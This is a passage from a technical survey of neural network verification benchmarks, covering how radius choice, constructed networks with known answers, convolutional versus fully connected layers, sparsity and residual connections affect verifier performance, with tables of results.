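*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the most recent separate results for the three networks, with 100 properties per network and the same limit of 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 83 properties on Base and 71 each on Wide and Deep. The paper's own verifier, BMiner, splits several neurons at once and then searches for the point at which the bound turns positive. Its better version solved 86 on Base, 73 on Wide and 77 on Deep. Base, the smallest network, was the easiest in these tests, the reverse of the order on the older properties.

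### What fixed and tuned radii measure

Lu and Kumar tuned their radii to compare ways of choosing splits, and the method works well for that purpose. De Palma and colleagues point out that the resulting dataset contains neither properties that every verifier solves easily nor properties that hardly any can solve. Almost every property can therefore help separate a good verifier from a worse one on the same network.

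The same tuning makes comparisons between networks unreliable. If a network is harder to verify, the search gives it a smaller radius, and the verification times end up similar. The effect of architecture then shows up in the radii, which papers usually report only as a range.

Tuning the radii can even reverse an effect. Suppose an old verifier takes eight times as long on network B as on network A at every radius. The benchmark's designers lower B's radii until the two networks take equally long to verify. A new verifier is twice as fast as the old one on A and four times as fast on B, at every radius. On the tuned benchmark, it takes half as long on B as on A, but at equal radii it would still take four times as long on B.

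With a fixed radius, every network has to meet the same requirement, so differences in difficulty appear in the verification times and the share of properties solved. *Beta-CROWN* gives an example with the MNIST networks that have five or eight layers of 100 or 200 neurons. The table gives shares of 1,000 test images. An image is unsettled if β-CROWN found no proof and an attack found no counterexample.

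| Network | Radius ε | Proved robust | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 69.9% | 14.3% |
| 8 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 62.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 77.4% | 12.7% |
| 8 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 73.5% | 17.6% |

At both widths, verification left more images unsettled for the deeper network. This is consistent with depth making verification harder, although the deeper networks also have 60 percent more neurons.

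At a fixed radius, verification time depends partly on how robust the particular trained network happens to be. A radius that is challenging for one network may be trivial for a more robust one, or so large for a less robust one that an attack quickly finds counterexamples for most images. If nearly all properties are either very easy or too hard to finish within the time limit, the mean time mostly reflects the number of timeouts.

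A better test of Wide and Deep would run the verifier on several trained copies of each network, using the same images and the same set of radii. Researchers could then compare the times at each radius, or the largest radius that a verifier can prove within a given time. The second measure also adapts the radius to each network, but it reports that radius as the result.

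## Constructed networks whose correct answer is known in advance

Training several copies of Wide and Deep would average out some chance differences between them, but the two architectures might still learn different kinds of function, and what a network learns affects how hard it is to verify. One VNN-COMP benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe relies on this effect. Its networks all have seven layers of 250 neurons, but they are trained with three different methods, two of which aim to make verification easier.

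Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the weights so that they can prove the correct answer by hand. They can then add layers or neurons without changing the answer. Troxell and colleagues did this in VeriStress-GT, a collection of 225 robustness problems. Every property in it is true, so a verifier has to find a proof and can't finish early with a counterexample. They ran the same five verifiers as on mnist_fc, with a limit of 600 seconds per problem.

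### Deep networks that shrink perturbations

The contractive networks in VeriStress-GT are stacks of convolutional blocks. Each block shrinks the largest change in any value to at most λ times its previous size, where λ is below 1. With λ = 0.8, ten blocks shrink a perturbation to at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, of its original size. At the radius of 0.02 that Troxell and colleagues used, no final value can change by more than 0.00215.

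The correct label's score is a constant Γ plus a weighted sum of these final changes, and every other label scores 0. If the absolute values of the output weights add up to 1, the property holds whenever Γ is above 0.00215. Adding more blocks shrinks the perturbation further. If each block instead enlarged perturbations by a factor of 1.25, ten blocks could make them 9.3 times as large.

All five verifiers solved all 50 contractive problems, with mean times from 2.0 seconds for nnenum to 232.4 seconds for NeuralSAT. The networks had between 2 and 10 blocks, and λ ranged from 0.70 to 0.98. Troxell and colleagues report only one mean time per verifier, with no breakdown by depth. But nnenum took only about 100 seconds in total, so ten blocks cannot have slowed it down much.

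These problems should be easy even for interval arithmetic. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most λ, the intervals shrink from block to block as well, and the final bound on the margin is positive without branching.

Unstable neurons loosen the bounds only slightly here. The triangle relaxation of a ReLU is off by at most a quarter of the width of the neuron's interval, so its errors shrink along with the intervals. Depth therefore adds little verification time in a contractive network, even if many neurons are unstable. NeuralSAT's mean time is probably long because of how it computes bounds, not because it needs to search, and the lack of a GPU may have made it longer.

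### Deep networks that receive a constant

The constant-on-box networks take this idea to its limit. Their first layers map every input in the region to the same point, so the layers after them receive a constant. For a single input coordinate x, the map is

t + max(α − x, 0) + max(x − β, 0),

where α and β lie on either side of the allowed range. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the builder can choose α = 0.3 and β = 0.7. Both ReLUs are then always off, and the output is always t.

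Interval arithmetic also shows this. The interval around t has width 0, and so does every interval after it, whatever the later weights are. All the later neurons are therefore stable, and the verifier only has to evaluate the network at one point.

Troxell and colleagues tested five such networks, with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 layers after the constant. Four verifiers solved all five problems, with mean times between 3.6 and 5.6 seconds. A fifth verifier, nnenum, does not support these networks.

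### Pairs of neurons that constrain each other

Other networks in VeriStress-GT are hard because their unstable neurons depend on one another. In one construction, neurons come in pairs with pre-activation values γ + v and γ − v, where v is a weighted sum of the changes in the input. Either value can be negative, but they add up to 2γ, so the larger one is always at least γ. The network takes the larger value from each pair and uses the smallest of these as the correct label's score. Every other label scores 0.

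If two pairs have γ = 0.1 and v ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 in each, the larger value in each pair, r₁ or r₂, lies between 0.1 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic misses the lower limit because it allows both ReLUs in a pair to output 0. The triangle relaxation can recover it because it uses the fact that the two values add up to 0.2.

The relaxation loses precision when the network compares the pairs. The network computes the smaller of r₁ and r₂ as r₁ − max(r₁ − r₂, 0), where r₁ − r₂ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. At r₁ = r₂ = 0.1, the triangle relaxation allows this last ReLU to output 0.25 instead of 0, so the lower bound on the score is −0.15, although the true minimum is 0.1. One split on r₁ − r₂ is enough for this case, but the largest test has 128 pairs, which require 127 comparisons.

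A convolutional version uses pairs of ReLUs that share an input s but add different constants to it. The score contains the average of max(s + b, 0) − max(s + c, 0) over all pairs, and each term is nonnegative because b > c. If s lies between −1 and 1, b = 0.1 and c = −0.1, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.405 for one pair, although the true minimum is 0. Averaging keeps this error from growing with the number of pairs, but with more pairs, the verifier has to split more of them to reduce the average error by the same amount.

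The table shows the number of problems each verifier solved and its mean time, including timeouts. The last row is for networks with a single hidden layer.

| Construction | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 50 | 50 (61 s) | 50 (8 s) | 50 (232 s) | 50 (4 s) | 50 (2 s) |
| Constant-on-box | 5 | 5 (4 s) | 5 (6 s) | 5 (5 s) | 5 (4 s) | not supported |
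| Opposed pairs | 14 | 13 (70 s) | 2 (508 s) | 6 (510 s) | 14 (21 s) | not supported |
| Convolutional pairs | 46 | 36 (177 s) | 34 (168 s) | 35 (236 s) | 36 (134 s) | 31 (204 s) |
| One hidden layer | 22 | 19 (170 s) | 12 (274 s) | 19 (161 s) | 19 (94 s) | not supported |

Marabou and NeuralSAT failed on most of the problems with opposed pairs, but PyRAT solved all 14 in 21 seconds on average. Every verifier had failures on the convolutional pairs. These networks don't completely separate the effect of instability from that of depth, because more opposed pairs need more comparisons, and combining 128 values two at a time takes at least seven successive layers. The convolutional networks also had between one and four layers before the pairs, which can widen the range of s.

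### Hard networks with one hidden layer

The networks in the last row are hard to verify even though they have only one hidden layer, with between 16 and 4,096 ReLUs. Each wrong label's score is a sum of ReLUs with non-negative weights, minus a constant. Such a sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the input region. Troxell and colleagues evaluated the corners and chose the constant so that every wrong label scores below the correct one. Verifiers don't use this argument, and they slowed down or timed out as the relative interval gap grew.

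Another benchmark in VNN-COMP, SAT ReLU, turns logical formulas into networks with one hidden layer. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable but can take any value from 0 to 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains how the network excludes the values in between. The expression x − max(2x − 1, 0) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the property can require it to be 0. A counterexample then exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

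The benchmark has 50 formulas that can be satisfied and 50 that cannot, with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers solved all 100 problems in the 2026 competition. Two others, PyRAT and NNV, found all 50 counterexamples, but PyRAT found only 39 of the 50 proofs and NNV found none. These networks have only one hidden layer, so the failures cannot come from bounds loosening with depth.

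### Predicting which problems time out

Troxell and colleagues describe each problem with five measures, which they call its difficulty profile. Four of these are the smallest margin found by sampling, the relative interval gap, the share of ReLUs that interval arithmetic leaves unstable, and the number, on a logarithmic scale, of clearly different gradients the margin has at the sampled inputs.

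The fifth, the effective gradient dimension, estimates how many input coordinates the margin depends on. For a gradient with entries g₁, …, gₙ, it is

(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²),

averaged over the sampled inputs. A gradient of (3, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, and a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 4. If the margin depends on only a few coordinates, a verifier may be able to isolate them with a few splits.

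The measures interact, since the share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers timed out when the effective gradient dimension was small. But a small gradient dimension doesn't guarantee a quick proof, because it was close to 0 in the hard networks with one hidden layer. Troxell and colleagues do not claim that their measures explain all the variation in verification time. The comparison also pools very different kinds of network, so a measure may predict timeouts partly because it indicates how the network was constructed.

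They applied the same measures to oval21, a convolutional benchmark of 30 problems. With the same time limit as on mnist_fc, Marabou solved 20 problems, NeuralSAT 18, α,β-CROWN 15, PyRAT 8 and nnenum 3. At most two verifiers solved each of problems 10 to 16, which all had an effective gradient dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value on mnist_fc.

Troxell and colleagues suggest that these problems are hard because the margin is sensitive to so many inputs. However, the measure cannot exceed the number of inputs, which is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so some of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from image size.

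### Rewriting a trained network without changing its function

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, start from a trained network instead of building one from scratch. Their tool, ReluSplitter, rewrites the network so that it has more unstable neurons but computes exactly the same function. It works on one layer at a time:

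1. Compute pre-activation bounds for the layer over the property's input region.
2. Choose neurons to split. By default, these are neurons that are always on.
3. For each one, pick a number τ between its bounds l and u.
4. Replace the neuron, whose pre-activation value is z, with two neurons that output max(z − τ, 0) and max(τ − z, 0). Both are unstable.
5. Add a layer that subtracts the second output from the first, adds τ and applies a ReLU. This restores max(z, 0). The new layer passes on the outputs of all other neurons unchanged.

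The tool also multiplies the two new neurons by random factors, which the added layer cancels. In a convolutional layer, the tool splits a whole filter at once and chooses the τ that makes the most outputs unstable.

In Li and Nguyen's example, a neuron computes max(x₁ + x₂ + 1, 0), with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. Its value before the ReLU lies between 3 and 7, so it is always on. With τ = 4.5, the new neurons' values before the ReLU range from −1.5 to 2.5 and from −2.5 to 1.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, they output 0 and 1.5, and the added layer computes 0 − 1.5 + 4.5 = 3, the same as the original neuron.

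The original layer had three neurons, two of them unstable. The rewritten network has two layers with a total of seven neurons, four of them unstable, so the worst-case number of phase combinations rises from 4 to 16. ReluSplitter adds neurons, but it adds only one layer no matter how many neurons it splits.

Interval arithmetic still gives the restored neuron its exact range of 3 to 7. Before the split, the triangle relaxation also gave the neuron's exact value at each input, but now it allows a range of values. When x₁ + x₂ = 3.5, for example, each new neuron outputs 0, but its triangle allows anything up to 0.94. The relaxation therefore allows the restored value to be anywhere between 3.56 and 5.44, when it is actually 4.5.

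### Separating the extra layer from the extra instability

To measure the effect of instability alone, Li and Nguyen also made a control version of each network, with the same added layer and number of neurons. The control divides a neuron into two parts with the same sign, such as 40 and 60 percent of its value, instead of splitting it at τ. Both parts are on exactly when the original neuron is on, so no stable neuron becomes unstable.

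The experiment used problems that the verifiers could already solve within one or two minutes, with the first ReLU layer changed and the time limit tripled. The table shows each verifier's time on the changed network divided by its time on the original, so 1 means no change. The last benchmark consists of residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median |
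|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ACAS | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| ACAS | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| ACAS | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| mnist_fc | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| mnist_fc | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
| mnist_fc | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
| mnist_fc | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |
| oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
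| oval21 | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

All three versions compute the same function, so the slowdown must come from how the network represents it. In most rows, the control version took about as long as the original, so the extra layer and neurons add little time by themselves. Marabou was even faster on the control versions of mnist_fc than on the originals. The main exception is α,β-CROWN on the residual networks, where it timed out on some control versions but quickly solved the corresponding ReluSplitter versions.

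The means are much higher than the medians because many problems were so easy that start-up took most of the time, while a few became far harder. One residual network problem took α,β-CROWN 186 times as long. Timeouts also hide part of the slowdown. On mnist_fc, Marabou timed out on 13 of the 41 rewritten problems, α,β-CROWN on 3, nnenum on 1 and NeuralSAT on none. When Li and Nguyen reran 55 timed-out problems from the two convolutional benchmarks with a limit of 20 minutes, only 7 were solved.

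Newer verifiers perform better on such networks. The 2026 competition included a ReluSplitter benchmark of 120 problems, some original and some rewritten. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and a newer verifier, Vibecheck, solved all of them, while NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94.

### From constructed networks to trained ones

Depth can add little verification time in a contractive network, but a trained classifier cannot get the same benefit just by shrinking its values. Suppose two images with different labels differ by at most 1 in every pixel. After ten blocks with λ = 0.8, their final values differ by at most 0.11, so the output weights have to be large to give the labels clearly different scores. Large weights also enlarge the remaining perturbation. The constructed network avoids this problem because its margin comes from the constant Γ and it does not have to distinguish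 between images. In a trained network, depth adds little verification time only if the bounds on a perturbation's effect shrink relative to the margin.

Known answers also help detect errors that would distort a comparison of verification times. Every property in VeriStress-GT is true, but Marabou reported five counterexamples, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Some verifiers reported false counterexamples when the radius was 99.9 percent of the largest radius at which the network is robust. On a trained network with no known answer, a false counterexample could be mistaken for a fast solution.

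ReluSplitter's results are closer to ordinary verification, because the network still computes a function learned in training. But ReluSplitter adds instability through pairs of neurons whose weights are negative multiples of each other, so a verifier could find and merge these pairs before it starts. Trained networks are unlikely to contain many such exact pairs, so merging them would probably do little to speed up verification.

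## Convolutional against fully connected layers

In the MNIST results of Tjeng and colleagues at ε = 0.1, a convolutional network with 48,064 ReLUs took far less time to verify than a fully connected network with 500. This difference may not be due to layer type alone, because the two networks were also trained with different methods. The table adds training method and accuracy to the earlier figures, along with a second version of the small convolutional network.

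| Network | Training | Test error | Unstable ReLUs | Labels ruled out | Search nodes | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | LP bounds | 1.2% | 312 of 48,064 | 6.9 | 8 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | LP bounds | 1.9% | 121 of 4,804 | 6.6 | 2 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 1.0% | 546 of 4,804 | 3.1 | 750 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, 2 layers of 200 | Adversarial | 4.0% | 55 of 400 | 4.8 | 87 | 3.7 s |
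| Fully connected, 1 layer of 500 | Semidefinite bounds | 4.2% | 298 of 500 | 0.0 | 4,641 | 312 s |

Training on LP bounds minimizes an upper limit on the network's worst-case error, computed with a linear relaxation. Semidefinite training does the same with a semidefinite relaxation. "Labels ruled out" is the average number of labels, out of ten, that the initial bounds eliminated before the search.

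### How much of the gap comes from training

The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but the adversarially trained one took 39 times as long to verify. It had 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and needed about 390 times as many search nodes. Training alone therefore made a much larger difference than the sevenfold difference between the large convolutional network and the fully connected one.

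The ranking is reversed among the adversarially trained networks, where verification takes 136 seconds for the convolutional network and 3.7 for the fully connected one. This isn't a fair comparison of layer types either, because the convolutional network has 12 times as many ReLUs and about a quarter of the test error, and the two training runs used different radii.

Training can offset the effect of a larger radius on verification time. Tjeng and colleagues verified four versions of the small convolutional network, trained on LP bounds for radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, each at its own radius. The mean times were 3.5, 7.3, 5.1 and 5.1 seconds, so quadrupling the radius increased the time by less than half. However, the test error rose from 1.9 to 26.1 percent. The version trained for 0.1 was also closely fitted to that radius, as its number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once the radius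 passed 0.102.

In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) aimed to reduce the number of unstable neurons. Their training method rewards a network for keeping its neurons' values similar between an image and a perturbed copy, so that fewer ReLUs change phase. They report that it sped up verification by up to 450 percent on convolutional networks of fixed architecture while preserving accuracy.

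### One filter and one fully connected neuron

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one neuron at each position. In the small network above, the first layer has 16 filters of 4 by 4 pixels, which move two pixels at a time. Each filter produces a 14 by 14 grid of neurons, or feature map, and the 16 maps together contain 3,136 neurons. Each of these neurons takes input from 16 pixels, while a neuron in a fully connected first layer takes input from all 784.

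Suppose every pixel can change by 0.1 in either direction, so its interval has width 0.2. If a neuron has n inputs and all its weights have the same absolute value, its interval has width 0.2n times that value. The table compares the two neurons under three assumptions about the weights.

| Absolute value of each weight | Width, 4 by 4 filter | Width, fully connected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for both | 0.16 | 7.84 | 49 |
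| 1/√n | 0.8 | 5.6 | 7 |
| 1/n | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

With equal weights, a convolutional filter's interval is 49 times narrower than a fully connected neuron's. Common initialization methods scale weights roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a neuron, which reduces the difference to a factor of 7. Scaling by 1/n removes it completely.

However, multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same positive number does not change whether it is unstable, because it multiplies both of the neuron's bounds by that number and so keeps their signs. To see which neuron is more likely to be unstable, we have to compare the largest possible change in each neuron's value with the value itself.

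Suppose every pixel is 0.5, the constants are zero, and each weight is randomly 0.05 or −0.05. Positive and negative terms then largely cancel. The filter's value is typically about 0.1, and perturbations can change it by at most 0.08. The fully connected neuron's value is typically about 0.7, but perturbations can change it by up to 3.92, so it is almost certain to be unstable. Relative to its typical value, the fully connected neuron can change 7 times as much as the filter, and this factor is the same in all three rows of the table.

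The advantage disappears if the weights do not cancel. If they are all 0.05, the two neurons' values are 0.4 and 19.6. Each value is five times its largest possible change, so both neurons are stable. Trained weights usually lie somewhere between these two cases.

Convolution also helps less in later layers. In the small network, each neuron in the second convolutional layer has 256 inputs, from a 4 by 4 patch of all 16 feature maps. Each neuron in the final hidden layer, which is fully connected, has 1,568. By the √n/4 rule for untrained networks, these two layers widen intervals by factors of 4 and 9.9, or about 40 in total. In the fully connected network with two layers of 200, the corresponding factor is only 3.5. Narrow intervals in the first layer therefore don't guarantee narrow ones at the output.

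### Patches that overlap

Adjacent 4 by 4 patches in the small network share 8 of their 16 pixels, so changing a shared pixel affects the neurons for both patches. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence.

For example, take three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 1 and 3, and a filter that averages two adjacent pixels. Its outputs are (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₂ + x₃)/2. Both lie between 1 and 3, so the ReLUs are always on. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, x₂ cancels, and the true range is −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2. Backward linear bounds are exact here because they substitute back to the pixels before taking the worst case.

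Sharing weights makes such cancellation more likely when the filter is smooth, because the shared pixel then has a similar weight in both patches. But shared weights alone do not make the outputs dependent. If the filter moved two pixels at a time over four pixels, the patches would not overlap, so the outputs would vary independently and interval arithmetic would give the exact range of their difference.

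Fully connected neurons share all their inputs, so interval arithmetic can lose just as much there.

### Making a fully connected network sparse

A convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero. To test the effect of zero weights, Tjeng and colleagues took the network with one layer of 500 ReLUs, set its smallest weights to zero and scaled up the others to keep the sum of absolute weights in each layer the same.

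| Zeros in hidden layer | Zeros in output layer | Test error | Mean time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.18% | 312 s | 16.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 4.22% | 196 s | 10.7% |
| 80% | 25% | 4.22% | 70 s | 3.2% |
| 90% | 25% | 4.93% | 22 s | 0.8% |

Removing 80 percent of the hidden layer's weights made verification 4.5 times as fast and hardly changed the test error. Narrower intervals are unlikely to be the main reason, since the rescaling keeps their average width in the hidden layer about the same. Leaving out the rescaling made little difference to the times. Tjeng and colleagues had expected zero weights to help by making the MILP smaller and reducing numerical problems.

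This is the best evidence here that sparsity itself speeds up verification, because the experiment starts from a single trained network. But the experiment doesn't involve shared weights or feature maps, and removing weights also changes the function the network computes. At 90 percent sparsity, attacks and searches found counterexamples for 18.0 percent of images, up from 14.4 percent.

### The time per subproblem

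Feature maps give convolutional networks many neurons, which makes each LP slow to solve. The two convolutional MNIST networks of Bunel and colleagues have the same layers but different numbers of filters. Solving an LP took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network, with 1,226 ReLUs, and more than 2 seconds on the larger one, with 4,804.

Which verifier did best also depended on the network. On the smaller network, BaBSR was faster than MIPplanet on easy properties but slightly worse on the hardest ones. On the larger network, it was better at every level of difficulty. Bunel and colleagues suggest that BaBSR's estimates of which ReLU to split become unreliable after many splits, and it may never have reached that stage on the larger network.

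In Tjeng and colleagues' table, the split between time computing bounds and time searching differs by network. For the small convolutional network trained on LP bounds, computing the bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds and the main search took 0.08. For the network with one hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives exact hidden bounds almost immediately, so the search probably took nearly all of the 312 seconds.

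Backward linear bounds greatly reduce the time per subproblem on convolutional networks. A verifier can pass these bounds back through a convolutional layer using another convolution, which skips the zero weights. Bounding one neuron in the small network's second layer involves 256 first-layer neurons that read 16 pixels each, so it takes 4,096 multiplications. It would take about 2.5 million if both layers were fully connected with the same numbers of neurons.

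Computing all the hidden bounds once on this convolutional network takes about 103 million multiplications, roughly as many as on the fully connected MNIST network with two layers of 256 units, even though the convolutional network has more than nine times as many ReLUs. The count is this low only if the verifier uses the convolution directly instead of first converting the layer to a full weight matrix.

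GPUs reduce the time further by processing many subproblems at once, cutting it from seconds to milliseconds on the convolutional networks Wide and Deep. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN can divide an input region into tens of thousands of pieces and bound them in parallel. Parallel bounding makes large convolutional networks practical to search but does not reduce the number of subproblems.

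### Splitting neurons in sparse layers

Sparsity makes bounds quicker to compute, but it can make splits less useful. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting a neuron in the sparsest convolutional layer often raised the lower bound less than splitting one in another layer.

The small MNIST network shows why this might happen. A neuron in its first layer feeds about 128 of the 1,568 neurons in the second, while in a fully connected network it would feed all of them. Fixing the neuron's phase also adds a constraint on only 16 pixels. A single split therefore tightens only a small part of the relaxation.

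If a network has a large convolutional layer with a small filter, BaBSR does not split that layer's unstable neurons until the estimated benefit of every other split is small. At that point, Bunel and colleagues consider the estimates unreliable and recommend another rule, such as choosing at random with a preference for less sparse layers.

Directly comparing the numbers of unstable neurons in convolutional and fully connected networks is misleading. A convolutional network may have hundreds of unstable neurons that each hardly affect the margin. The search can finish without splitting them unless their combined effect is large enough to prevent a proof. The verifier may then have to split many of them, because each split achieves little.

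### Removing neurons before the search

Local connections also allow a verifier to leave out parts of the network. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, present a tool called CNN-Abs that works as follows:

1. Find the deepest convolutional or pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it, and compute bounds for its neurons.
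2. Remove everything before this layer, and let each of its neurons take any value within its bounds.
3. Run an exact verifier on the smaller network. A proof also holds for the original network, because the smaller one allows all of its behaviour.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, check it on the original network. If it is false, restore some of the neurons along with everything that feeds them, and go back to step 3.

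Restoring a neuron also restores the earlier neurons that feed into it, directly or through other neurons. In a convolutional network, these are only some of the neurons in the earlier layers, but in a fully connected network they would be all of them, so the method would save very little.

Ostrovsky and colleagues ran CNN-Abs with Marabou on 900 robustness problems, using three MNIST networks of 2,719 to 4,636 neurons and a limit of one hour per problem. CNN-Abs solved 1.13 times as many problems as Marabou alone. On the problems that both solved, it reduced the mean time by 15.7 percent and the median by 24.6 percent. Some of the gain may come from the tighter bounds that CNN-Abs computes for max-pooling.

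Nearly all of CNN-Abs's improvement over Marabou alone was on true properties, including 61 on which Marabou timed out. On false properties, the two took about equally long, and CNN-Abs often had to restore the whole network before it found a real counterexample.

In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) use the similarity of neighbouring pixels instead. Their method removes neurons whose output intervals all lie close to the same value. It then adds their combined effect on the next layer as an interval, so a proof for the reduced network still holds for the original. They report that verification time falls about as much as the number of neurons does. With a different set-based method, *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) removed 90 percent of the neurons in each layer of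 a CIFAR-10 network that had up to 32,768 neurons per layer. The reduction and analysis together took 3.19 seconds on average.

### Direct comparisons of the two layer types

No published experiment appears to compare exact verification times for convolutional and fully connected networks with training, accuracy and radius all matched. Xu, Shriver and colleagues came closest in a trial that varied a single factor. They compared two-layer MNIST networks with the same number of neurons, one with a fully connected layer and the other with a convolutional layer. They trained each network 10 times and tested it on 10 robustness properties.

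The number of properties the verifier could settle varied with the layer type. But this verifier was a version of ERAN that computes backward bounds without branching, so it is incomplete. The trial therefore measured how often its bounds were tight enough to settle a property, not how long an exact verifier would take. Xu, Shriver and colleagues also do not say that the two networks were equally accurate.

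More recently, Liao, Genest and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on seven networks with a limit of 2,000 seconds (*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, 2025). The table shows the results for four of them. Undecided images have neither a proof nor a known counterexample.

| Network | ReLUs | Radius ε | Accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 0.026 | 99% | 40% | 50% |
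| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 0.035 | 100% | 44% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 16,634 | 2/255 | 78% | 42% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 8/255 | 29% | 25% | 0% |

Half of the images remained undecided for the smallest network and none for the largest, which Liao and colleagues cite as evidence that the number of ReLUs is a poor measure of difficulty. The table is much weaker evidence about layer types. The convolutional network's radius is less than a third of the smallest fully connected network's, and the images come from a different dataset. The residual network's developers trained it to be easy to verify, which made it much less accurate.

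The verifier's settings matter too. *Beta-CROWN* left only 14.3 percent of images unsettled on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 at the same radius. The difference may arise because α,β-CROWN can use MILPs to tighten hidden bounds before branching. Liao and colleagues note that this refinement is only practical on networks with up to about 2,000 ReLUs, so it would favour small fully connected networks in a comparison.

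Longer time limits helped only a little with either layer type. Raising the limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of images proved robust from 33 to 40 percent on the smallest network and from 34 to 42 percent on the convolutional one. Liao and colleagues explain that the number of subproblems a verifier can process grows linearly with time, while the number it needs to process can grow exponentially.

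*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2026 evaluation of 44 networks, does not match the radii either. Even among its fully connected MNIST networks, the radii range from 0.004 to 0.04.

A matched comparison would be difficult to design because convolutional layers share weights between neurons and fully connected layers do not. The first layer of the small MNIST network has 3,136 neurons but only 272 separate weights and constants. A fully connected layer with as many neurons would have about 2.5 million. When Xu, Shriver and colleagues generated variants of the steering network DAVE-2, removing all the convolutional layers made the fully connected ones so large that they were hard to train, and they had to restrict such variants in the benchmark.

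## Residual connections

Deep image classifiers often contain residual connections, also called skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and then add it to their output. A residual block computes

y = x + F(x)

where x is the block's input and F, the branch, is usually two convolutional layers with a ReLU between them. Many blocks apply another ReLU to the sum. If F changes the size or number of the feature maps, a linear layer on the skip path gives x the same shape.

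A residual connection adds a block's input x to its output F(x). Addition is linear, so a MILP can encode it with a linear equation and no binary variable. Each unstable ReLU inside F or after the sum needs a binary variable, as it would in a network without skip connections. Any extra verification time therefore has to come from the bounds or from depth. Networks with skip connections tend to have many layers because the connections make very deep networks easier to train.

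### Two paths from one input

A single ReLU is enough to show the effect on the bounds. Let y = x − max(x, 0), with x between −1 and 1. Then y equals x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so the true range of y is −1 to 0.

Interval arithmetic bounds the two paths separately. The skip path ranges from −1 to 1 and the branch from −1 to 0, so the computed range of y is −2 to 1. But y can't reach −2, because x would have to be −1 on the skip path and 1 in the branch at the same time.

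For y = x − ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], backward linear bounds keep x as a variable shared by both branches. The ReLU's upper line is (x + 1)/2, which gives y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2 ≥ −1. Its lower line is αx, which gives y ≤ (1 − α)x. With α = 1, the upper bound is 0, and the resulting range [−1, 0] is exact. With α = 0, the upper bound is 1, no better than interval arithmetic, so a verifier may have to tune α for the upper bound to benefit from the shared input.

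If a second block of the same kind follows, its input is never positive, so its ReLU is always off. But interval arithmetic allows inputs up to 1, so the ReLU wrongly appears unstable and the computed range widens to between −3 and 1. After k blocks, the computed range is −(k + 1) to 1, while the true range is still −1 to 0.

### Interval growth over many blocks

If interval arithmetic makes each branch's output at most L times as wide as its input, adding the input x makes the block's output at most 1 + L times as wide as its input. A ReLU after the addition cannot widen it. Over k blocks, intervals can therefore grow by a factor of up to (1 + L)^k. Without the skip connections, the limit is L^k. The table compares the two limits for eight blocks.

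| L | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 256 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 390,625 |
| 18 | 11 billion | 17 billion |

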